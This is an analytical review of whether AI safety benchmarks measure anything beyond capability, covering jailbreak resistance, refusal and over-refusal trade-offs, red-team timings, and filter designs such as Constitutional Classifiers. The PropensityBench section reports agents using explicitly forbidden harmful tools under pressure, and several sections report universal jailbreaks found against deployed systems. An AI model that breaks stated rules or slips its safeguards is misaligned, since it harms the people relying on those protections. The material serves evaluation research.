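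The second recommendation favours metrics with an adjustment for capability built in, as in one of the study's two measures of calibration. A simpler remedy would be to test every safety method on the same model, so that capability stays fixed. Ren and colleagues accept that this works when researchers do it, but they think such norms are weak. In research on image recognition, for example, early measures of robustness to corrupted images adjusted for general accuracy, but later work drifted towards measures that did not.

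*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their forum post about the study, limits the argument to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on. Scores on tests meant to detect when a model has reached a dangerous level of ability should follow capability.

### How certain the jailbreak result is

A correlation from 26 models is imprecise. Fisher's transformation gives a rough 95% interval. It converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the two results back. For human-written jailbreaks, r is −0.314 and n is 26:

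- z = −0.325, and the margin is 1.96/√23 = 0.409
- the limits are −0.734 and 0.084, which convert back to correlations of −0.63 and +0.08

The data are compatible both with more capable models being considerably easier to jailbreak and with capability making no difference. The interval for TAP, one of the automated attacks, is −0.70 to −0.05, which barely excludes zero, whereas the interval for ETHICS is 0.64 to 0.92.

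Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes 26 independent models. Eight of them are versions of Qwen1.5, from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, and five more are Llama models from Meta. Models from one developer share data and training methods, so another Qwen model adds less information than a model from another developer. If the 26 models provided only as much information as 13 independent ones, the interval for human-written jailbreaks would run from −0.74 to +0.29. Nobody knows the right number of independent models, but researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single models, as Desai and colleagues do.

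Correlations found in a small set of models can disappear when more models are added. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, but +0.02 after the set grew to 18.

So the negative sign is only weak evidence that more capable models resist jailbreaks less. There is better evidence that resistance did not rise strongly with capabilities score in this group of models, because even the wider interval stops at +0.29, far below the correlations for ETHICS or TruthfulQA.

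### What the study did not measure

It is less clear whether that result is evidence about scale itself, because Ren and colleagues did not measure safety effort. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* noted that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety work. The commenter added that the correlations can change when developers change their methods. For example, the WMDP correlation could become positive if developers of the most capable models began removing dangerous knowledge. Someone could also lower or raise a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

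Changing one of the five invented models can reverse the sign of the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance. Suppose the developer of model D gives it more safety training, so that it resists 95% of jailbreaks instead of 50%, while its capability and the other four models stay the same. The correlation goes from −0.3 to +0.2.

This objection most weakens the high correlations, since it offers another explanation for them. It is harder to apply to jailbreaks, where the correlation was slightly negative even though extra safety training for the more capable models should have raised it. But in this group, the more capable models may have received less safety training. Mistral's two Mixtral models have two of the four highest capabilities scores (4.85 and 3.35), while Meta's three Llama 2 chat models, which had extensive safety training, score between −1.86 and 1.21. If Mistral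 put less work into refusal than Meta did, the correlation would fall for a reason unrelated to capability. This is plausible because attack success in *HarmBench* depended much more on model family than on size. If the developers had put equal effort into safety, greater capability might have helped, as it did in the experiments by Chang and colleagues.

One of the study's authors replied to the commenter and accepted most of this. The author wrote that the correlations do not show a causal or built-in connection and depend on which models and capability tests are used. The author still defended them as a practical starting point for working out which problems will persist, and thought the method made most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even from the same family. An earlier draft had emphasized such groups more. The published jailbreak figures separate base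 models from chat models but combine chat models from eight developers.

Capability also depends on more than size. Llama 3 8B has a capabilities score of 1.10, almost equal to Llama 2 70B's 1.21 and above Qwen1.5 72B's 0.76. Training compute is closer to what most people mean by scale, and in base models it correlated 96.5% with the capabilities score. In chat models, jailbreak resistance correlated even more weakly with compute than with capability, at between −9.2% and −22.5%.

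All the models had open weights and date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, but the capabilities score they calculated for GPT-4o was clearly higher than that of every open model. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about the best models of its own time, let alone those of late 2026. The forum post warns that the correlations can change as models improve. It notes that TruthfulQA scores appeared to follow scale less closely among weaker models, and predicts that resistance to sycophancy will also come to follow scale.

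Another commenter found it confusing that Ren and colleagues pair the correlation with the slope of a line fitted to the scores. A second measure is useful because a rank correlation shows whether scores rise with capability, but not by how much. If the five invented models had scored 80.1, 80.3, 80.0, 80.4 and 80.5 on the ethics quiz, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the scores would differ by at most half a point, too little for a company to advertise as progress. The commenter suggested reporting either the correlation together with how much scores vary between models, or only the slope. An author agreed that low variation would make a benchmark less open to safetywashing, since a deliberate improvement in safety would stand out. The author also defended using principal components instead of a plain average of the capability tests, but expected both to give similar results.

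### What a high or low correlation does not show

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would have a correlation of about zero and would pass the study's filter. A test can also be bad in many other ways. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure, without accounting for how severe a failure was. A jailbreak test that counts an insult and a weapon recipe equally has this fault even if its scores are unrelated to capability.

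A property can still matter when it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, that is a real improvement for their users, even though the developer may deserve no special credit for it. Some properties that improve with capability are also useful for safety training, such as the ability to identify harm, which Anthropic relied on in *Constitutional AI*. Also, a score that rises with scale may still rise too slowly or stop short of the level needed.

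A safety benchmark may also correlate highly with capability because it fails to capture the problem it was designed to measure, according to the forum post. TruthfulQA, for example, is used to test honesty but mostly measures whether a model knows the facts. Its correlation of 81.2% is therefore little evidence about whether a capable model would lie to its own advantage. It would be a serious mistake to conclude that scale will make models honest. Ren and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and they recommend building a better test of honesty.

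Part of the disagreement is about what counts as safety research. Ren and colleagues define it as a set of research goals that can be separated, by measurement, from general advances in capability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broader definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, though they argue against other rivals. Under their definition, work on making models repeat fewer falsehoods is safety research because of its aim, even if scores also improve as models grow. Under the narrower definition, it stops counting once general capability gains produce the same improvement. The narrower definition seems sensible for deciding which research to fund next, but rather odd as an account of what safety is, since a technique that made jailbreak resistance improve with scale would remove jailbreak resistance from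 the field.

The broader definition also makes accusations of safetywashing harder to prove. A commenter on *beware safety washing* pointed out that outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The word could be used to attack anyone with different priorities, such as a researcher who works on biased systems because they cause harm now. The post's author agreed that this was a good point. Both sides can at least examine a reported correlation with capability, if they also know which models it covers and how much safety work each had received.

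## Later correlations across models, and why they disagree

Four later studies tested mostly newer models than Ren and colleagues did, and three of them included closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. None found that more capable models reliably refuse harmful requests more often. The studies seem to conflict on whether models that refuse harmful requests more often also refuse harmless ones more often. Much of that conflict comes from one unusual model and from differences in what counted as a failure.

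### Which tests should agree

Psychologists check that a new questionnaire's results agree with those of other questionnaires about the same trait (convergent validity) and agree less with those of questionnaires about different traits (discriminant validity). If a new anxiety test ranked people in the same order as a vocabulary test, it would probably be measuring vocabulary.

Desai and colleagues adapted both checks to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 chat models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best models barely beat the typical one and four because the scores depended on how a model formatted its answers. They grouped the rest by what each benchmark's creators said it measured, such as reasoning, ethics or refusal, and calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

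The capability tests passed the first check but not the second. Their scores correlated with one another, but reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with knowledge tests as with other reasoning tests. The average correlation between safety tests of the same kind was 0.29 lower than between capability tests of the same kind. Pairs of refusal tests often had correlations near zero, and some were negative.

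This doesn't necessarily make the refusal tests bad. Some use plain requests, others use jailbreaks, and one includes requests in German, French and Spanish, so a model could do well on one and badly on another. Some may also be too easy to rank models reliably. For example, every model Wang and colleagues tested in *Safety, or Just Capability?* refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful prompts in XSTest.

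Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with other kinds of safety test, although the average difference was only 0.04. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The unsafe behaviour group includes WMDP, the test of weapons knowledge on which a wrong answer counts as safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A safe score can therefore reflect refusals as well as a lack of knowledge.

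Only refusal and over-refusal did not follow capability in this way. Scores on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, correlated far more closely with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

### Do refusal and over-refusal need separate scores?

Rankings can hide differences in how models answer individual questions, so Desai and colleagues also analysed single answers. They used a simple model from educational testing:

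P(model m succeeds on item i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − b_i))

Here θ_m is the model's level on whatever the test measures, and b_i is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this equation once with a single θ for each model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark, then used both fits to predict held-out answers. If separate values predict much better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

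They measured the improvement in AUC, a score for predictions on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate values raised AUC by only 0.012, both for pairs of capability tests and for pairs of one ethics test and one capability test. The improvement was 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal, the largest for any pairing.

This result doesn't show that refusal and over-refusal are independent. In the equation with a single θ, a model with a higher value does better on both tests, so the equation can't describe a trait such as caution, which helps on one and hurts on the other. Before fitting, Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests, which had a negative relationship with capability. They don't report doing this for refusal and over-refusal, so some of the 0.062 may come from a single trait with opposite effects on the two scores.

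### Scoring format and concept

Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests better than a shared concept did. Some tests are multiple choice, some compare a short answer with the correct one, and others use a judge model to assess a longer response. The researchers used both factors to predict the correlation between each pair of tests, and the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between tests with a judge model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero.

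This is weaker evidence about refusal than it sounds. The analysis covered only tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Judge models scored all but one of the refusal tests and none of the others, so a test's format almost always matches the concept it measures. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the one exception, a multiple-choice version of the refusal test SG-Bench, and on how similar the rankings from reasoning and comprehension tests are.

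Model rankings on the multiple-choice version, the exception, were closer to those on other multiple-choice tests than to those on refusal tests with written answers. Scores on this version also had correlations of about 0.5 with scores on two reasoning tests. Like the multiple-choice safety test in Ren and colleagues' study, it seems to measure recognition of harm more than refusal.

### Do models that refuse more also over-refuse more?

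Across the 53 models, Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal scores and over-refusal scores, where higher is better on both. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. This seems to contradict the 21-model audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, which found a near-zero correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. Lower is better for both of the audit's rates, so a negative correlation means a trade-off in both studies.

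The audit's figure depends heavily on Airavata-7B, which had high rates of both over-refusal and harmful compliance. It refused more than three times as many of the harmless OR-Bench prompts as any other model. The audit used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, and one distant point can change it greatly. A rank correlation limits this influence because it counts Airavata's over-refusal rate only as the highest of 21.

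The table shows how much the choice matters. The three middle figures don't appear in the audit but can be calculated from its published rates for each model.

| Models and prompts | Type of correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 models, OR-Bench | Pearson | −0.03 |
| 20 models, OR-Bench, without Airavata | Pearson | −0.40 |
| 21 models, OR-Bench | Rank | −0.31 |
| 21 models, XSTest | Pearson | −0.31 |
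| 53 models, average over pairs of tests | Rank | −0.42 |

On XSTest, Airavata refused only 1.6% of harmless prompts, so it was no longer an outlier, and the trade-off appeared even with Airavata included. The audit's data are therefore much closer to the larger study's result than the headline figure suggests. They are also imprecise, because the audit covered only 21 models. A rough 95% interval around the rank correlation of −0.31 runs from −0.65 to +0.14, which includes both −0.42 and zero.

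The studies also scored answers to harmful prompts differently. Al Hasan and Biswas had judge models label each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and only unsafe compliance counted against a model. If a user asks for reasons why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them, and the model disputes the premise, their audit would count the answer as safe, but a test that measures refusal would probably count it as a failure to refuse. A model that responds this way to harmful prompts can score well in the audit while refusing very little. Qwen-2.5-32B, for instance, refused 0.17% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and gave no unsafe answers to the harmful ones.

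Errors by the judges could also have hidden a trade-off in the audit, because random errors usually pull a correlation towards zero. The two judges' results correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. One of the researchers reread 50 XSTest answers on which the judges had disagreed, and reported agreeing with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. The two counts can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases. In the larger study, changing the default judge only moved the correlation from −0.42 to −0.48.

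The correlation between harmful compliance and over-refusal also depends on whether the models differ in how cautious they are or in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Greater caution reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal, which produces a negative correlation, while better judgement reduces both and produces a positive one. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B seem to differ mainly in caution, since Llama refuses more harmless prompts and DeepSeek complies with far more harmful ones. Airavata makes both mistakes often, so its problem is probably poor judgement. In a group with both kinds of difference, the correlation can be near zero even though making any one model more cautious, without improving its judgement, would reduce its harmful compliance and increase its over-refusal.

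The trade-off may be weakening. Desai and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 for models released before October 2024 and −0.30 for later ones. We would expect this if newer models were better at telling the two kinds of request apart. However, each group has fewer than 30 models and they did not test whether the correlations differ, so the difference could be due to chance.

### When the metric or the sample changes the answer

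Wang and colleagues studied safety tests for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. They used up to 22 models from nine developers and measured each model's knowledge with MMLU and GPQA, two question-and-answer tests of academic subjects. Three of the safety tests covered most of the models:

- In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe.
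- In InjecAgent, an agent comes across malicious instructions in the material its tools return, and the score depends on whether it follows them.
- In AgentHarm, a user asks an agent to carry out a harmful task with several steps.

AgentHarm is the closest of the three to a test of refusal, while R-Judge measures recognition of harm. R-Judge's usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

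F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all 301, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 301/571 = 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. OpenAI's o3-mini, which correctly passed 97% of the safe records, scored only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones. Like a refusal rate reported without over-refusal, F1 can reward a model for treating everything as unsafe.

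The choice of metric also determines whether R-Judge appears to measure capability. The table gives R-Judge's rank correlations with the two knowledge tests across 20 models.

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two rates below) | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Share of unsafe records caught | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Share of safe records passed | 0.16 | 0.07 |

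Every row uses the same model answers, but the result depends on how they are scored. The test appears to mostly follow capability when scored by F1, but hardly at all when scored by the share of safe records passed. The correlation between that share and MMLU also changed as more models were added, falling from 0.85 for the first nine to 0.16 for all 20.

The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm went from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with 18. Among the seven, models that passed more safe records in R-Judge had seemed to do worse on AgentHarm. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation across all 18 isn't very stable either, since leaving out one developer's models could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

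The safest model on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.89 out of 1, although it had the second-lowest GPQA score of the 18 models. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Some of this small model's apparent safety may therefore be incompetence, as in the comparisons within model families.

### Two tests of harmful compliance that agree

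Two safety tests can agree merely because both follow capability. To check for this, Wang and colleagues used a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores agree among models with similar knowledge. They calculated it in three steps:

1. Rank the models on each safety test and on knowledge.
2. Predict each safety rank from the knowledge rank with a straight line, and keep the difference between the actual rank and the prediction.
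3. Correlate the differences for one safety test with those for the other.

A model with a positive difference on both tests is safer than its knowledge would predict on both. The textbook formula gives nearly the same answer. If two safety scores A and B have a correlation of r_AB with each other, and correlations of r_AK and r_BK with knowledge, then:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AK × r_BK) / √((1 − r_AK²) × (1 − r_BK²))

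Suppose A and B correlate at 0.60, and each correlates with knowledge at 0.70. The partial correlation between A and B, controlling for knowledge, is (0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.22, so shared knowledge accounts for most of the agreement. If neither correlated with knowledge, the partial correlation would stay at 0.60.

Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate jailbreak test that put 50 forbidden requests into three published jailbreak templates. Across 19 models, the partial correlation was +0.72 after adjusting for academic knowledge. Models that completed less of AgentHarm's harmful tasks also tended to give less harmful help under jailbreaks. This agreement is good evidence of convergent validity, because AgentHarm involves tools and several steps while the jailbreak test involves only written answers. Neither R-Judge nor InjecAgent showed a clear relationship with the jailbreak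 test after the same adjustment.

General caution doesn't seem to explain the agreement either. Among 17 models, AgentHarm scores were almost uncorrelated with over-refusal on XSTest (−0.01 after adjusting for knowledge). But most of these models rarely over-refused, so a real relationship could have gone unnoticed.

The interval around the +0.72 correlation is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, because the 19 models come from only eight developers. To compute it, the researchers repeatedly drew eight developers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the correlation each time. Some draws left out a developer whose models strengthened the correlation, and others included that developer several times.

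Missing results add further uncertainty, because two other models had no valid AgentHarm score. Whatever scores the researchers assigned to them, the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would stretch from −0.22 to +0.90. The two tests probably agree, but it is unclear how strongly.

### Capability and refusal in newer models

Wang and colleagues later extended the jailbreak test to 41 models from 12 developers, including models from 2026. The correlation between knowledge and jailbreak resistance rose from +0.08 across the original 21 models to +0.34. This is the most favourable result in the four studies for the idea that refusal improves with capability. The interval for the new correlation, +0.03 to +0.60, is probably too narrow, because here the researchers resampled individual models instead of developers. The interval for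 the change from +0.08 includes zero.

The correlation differs by developer. Among the six developers with at least four models, it was positive for Anthropic (+0.67), OpenAI (+0.64) and Alibaba's Qwen (+0.80), and −0.40 for Meta, Google and Mistral. None of these figures is reliable by itself, because no developer had more than eight models. However, jailbreak resistance differed greatly between developers. Even among the more knowledgeable models, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences between developers accounted for a little over half of the variation that knowledge did not explain.

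Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tested a different kind of restraint. They gave an agent a task and two simulated tools for completing it. The safe tool always returned an error, while the harmful one worked but was explicitly forbidden. A series of messages then increased the pressure on the agent, for example by bringing a deadline closer. The 12 models tested used the harmful tool at least once in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it.

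When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so they could evidently state the rule and still break it. OpenAI's o4-mini used the harmful tools more often when their names sounded innocent (59.3% of scenarios) than when they sounded harmful (15.8%), although it received the same warning about the consequences in both cases.

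Sehwag and colleagues compared the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from this kind of safety. Twelve models are too few to support that conclusion. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.50 to +0.64, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The sign of the reported correlation is also unclear, because the text describes it as a correlation with safety and the chart's caption as one with the rate of harmful choices.

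The individual results are more useful than the correlation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool in 79.0% of scenarios and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in 68.0%, compared with 12.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 10.5% for OpenAI's o3. Size may have helped within Meta's Llama 3.1 family, where the rate fell from 66.5% at 8 billion parameters to 55.4% at 70 billion. But the 70-billion-parameter model still used the harmful tool far more often than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B (22.9%), which is less than half its size. The test measures whether an agent breaks a rule to finish a legitimate task, so it is only indirect evidence about whether models refuse users' harmful requests.

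Together, the studies suggest that capability is a poor predictor of how well a model refuses harmful requests. Capability correlated somewhat negatively with jailbreak resistance in Ren and colleagues' models and somewhat positively in the newer group. Differences in safety effort could have influenced both results. None of the four later studies measured that effort, so they can't show how much of the difference between developers comes from it. Some of that difference could come from pretraining data or from how much over-refusal each company will accept.

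## Tests of deployed systems and the effort put into protecting them

The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. It attributes most of the difference in how well they resist misuse to the effort companies put into protecting them. It tests whole systems, so its results cover filters and monitors as well as the model's own refusals. The evidence supports its conclusion fairly well, but the institute gives no figures for effort, and companies rarely do.

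### Ten minutes and seven hours

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute measured protection by how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. The jailbreak also had to produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The experts got past one system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak worked. For another system, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to devise a new jailbreak. Better safeguards made misuse harder but did not prevent it, since the experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

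The times varied in three ways. The figures are from a talk by a researcher at the institute, Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*:

- **Provider:** Recent models from different companies took anywhere from about 30 minutes to about five hours.
- **Type of request:** One model took about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.
- **Access:** Models with open weights were much easier to attack, because anyone who has the weights can train away the refusals and leave out the filters.

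Comparing the types of request is especially informative because the model's size and general capability were the same in both cases. Davies attributes the difference to companies' targeted work on biological misuse. Some of it may instead arise because, as the institute points out, requests with few harmless uses are easier to block without turning away legitimate users.

Large differences between providers remained in July 2026, when FAR.AI ran the tests for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. It tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on four leading models, in five areas covering weapons and cyberattacks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable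 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to FAR.AI, the weaker systems lacked protections that are publicly described and that other developers already use. If so, their developers could have protected them better without making the models more capable. The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 also looks more like targeted work than greater capability. The number of expert-designed jailbreaks that worked in biology fell from ten to zero, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

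Passing this test doesn't show that a system is secure, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 either, but the UK AI Security Institute developed one for that model's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. In February 2026 the institute also announced an automated technique that can produce universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

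### How much capability explains

The institute's evidence on capability comes from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated settings, each with its own rules. In one, a medical clerk had access to the records of 100 patients but was not allowed to reveal one patient's records to another. The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

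The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. The institute compared the models' resistance to these attacks with their scores on the GPQA knowledge test. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

The correlation is the square root of 0.097, or about 0.31. Davies confirms that it was positive, so the more capable models did slightly better. Wang, Han and colleagues found a similar correlation of +0.34 between knowledge and jailbreak resistance across 41 models. The estimate of 0.31 is imprecise. If the calculation used all 19 models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.17 to +0.67, so capability could account for anywhere from none of the variation to about 45% of it.

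Pairs of models from the same company provide some further evidence. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but was not proportionally more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. The second comparison may be unfair, because o4-mini was not in the competition and so faced only attacks developed against other models.

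The competition also tested refusal only in part. Most of the settings tested whether an agent would follow the rules set by the business using it, and only one of the four categories covered harmful or prohibited content. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks in the conversation. The direct attacks are closer to a user asking for harmful help, but the institute's correlation doesn't separate them from the hidden ones.

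### How separate filters work

A company can make its system safer without changing how often the model refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence from Anthropic in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. If either detects dangerous content, the system blocks the exchange. Anthropic trains the classifiers on synthetic examples based on a constitution, a written set of rules about what is allowed.

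Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three later designs, which Anthropic developed mainly to catch more attacks and reduce costs:

1. **Exchange classifier.** A single filter reads the answer together with the request, so it can catch answers that would look harmless in isolation.
2. **Two stages.** A small classifier screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. Because the small classifier doesn't block anything itself, it can afford to be oversensitive.
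3. **Production system.** A probe replaces the small classifier. It reads the protected model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway, so it costs almost nothing to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

The final score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe makes use of the gap between recognising harm and declining to help.

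The table compares the designs. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
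| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier and the two-stage system both protected Claude Opus 4 and had almost the same failure rate, but the two-stage system cost less than a fifth as much to run. Since the protected model was the same, the saving came entirely from changes to the filters. Part of the saving came from building the filters on newer models, so general progress in AI can make safeguards cheaper.

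It is less certain that the production system is safer than the older filters. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts, but the failure rate in the table is based on a single serious failure. At the older filters' rate, we would expect three or four, so finding only one could be luck.

### What the filters cost users and developers

The first published version of the filters added 23% to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use in practice. The production system refuses about 0.05% of requests, and it would add less than 1% to the compute if the older filters in the table needed about as much as the first version.

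That average is low because most traffic has nothing to do with weapons or chemistry. A filter that has little effect on the average user can still be a serious obstacle for a research chemist. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in the harder GPQA.

Larger filters wrongly blocked fewer of these questions while stopping the same share of attacks. Scale does improve safety in this case, but the relevant size is the filter's, and a developer has to decide to build a larger filter and pay to run it.

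### Changes from one release to the next

If refusal improved automatically as companies released more capable models, newer models should do better on the same test. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) checked this in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* by giving 726 harmful prompts to two generations of models from four companies. Half the prompts included images. People rated how harmful each response was and marked flat refusals such as "I can't help with that." The table shows percentages, with the last two columns calculated from the published counts.

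| Model | Any harmful content | Very or extremely harmful | Flat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 9.4 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9 | 3.2 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62 | 37.6 | 2.1 |
| Pixtral Large | 55 | 29.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39 | 20.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen Omni | 34 | 18.2 | 40.0 |

From one generation to the next, harmful content became more common in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and somewhat less common in Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen models. The differences between companies were mostly larger than these changes.

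GPT-5 almost never refused outright, but it gave harmless answers to 73% of the prompts. This fits OpenAI's switch to training models to give safe answers rather than to refuse. The share of responses with any harmful content was 8 percentage points higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, but the share rated very or extremely harmful fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. Whether GPT-5 was safer therefore depends on how much weight one gives to milder harms.

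Some of the apparent change may come from a change of raters. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, apparently with no overlap, and the second group could have found more mild harm because it was stricter. The rates of harmful content for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are also much lower in the paper's text than in its table. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's good results to frequent refusals, but GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused far more often. They tested the models through the companies' online services, so they could not tell whether changes in training, filters or something else caused the results.

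Companies publish their own results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The scores are often nearly perfect, which leaves little room for improvement. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response rose from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives a figure of 99.78% for Opus 4.5, but over-refusal also rose, from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 to 0.23%.

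In 2026 the trend reversed for at least one model. Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless responses 97.84% of the time, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model. These figures are from *Section 8*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. Almost all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added. Mythos Preview also refused benign requests less often (0.06% compared with 0.71%), so it may simply have been less cautious.

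Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was substantially more capable than Opus 4.8 but handled harmful requests about equally well. Adding safety instructions on Anthropic's own website improved its responses further, with no change to the model. According to its system card, Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, refused malicious cyber requests in a coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless requests more often.

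OpenAI's results don't rise steadily either. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 97.1% on one of the company's safety tests, GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. OpenAI doesn't say exactly what the test measures, so these may not be refusal rates.

In independent tests, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that one newer Anthropic model was less robust than its predecessor, although the model carrying out the attacks had changed too.

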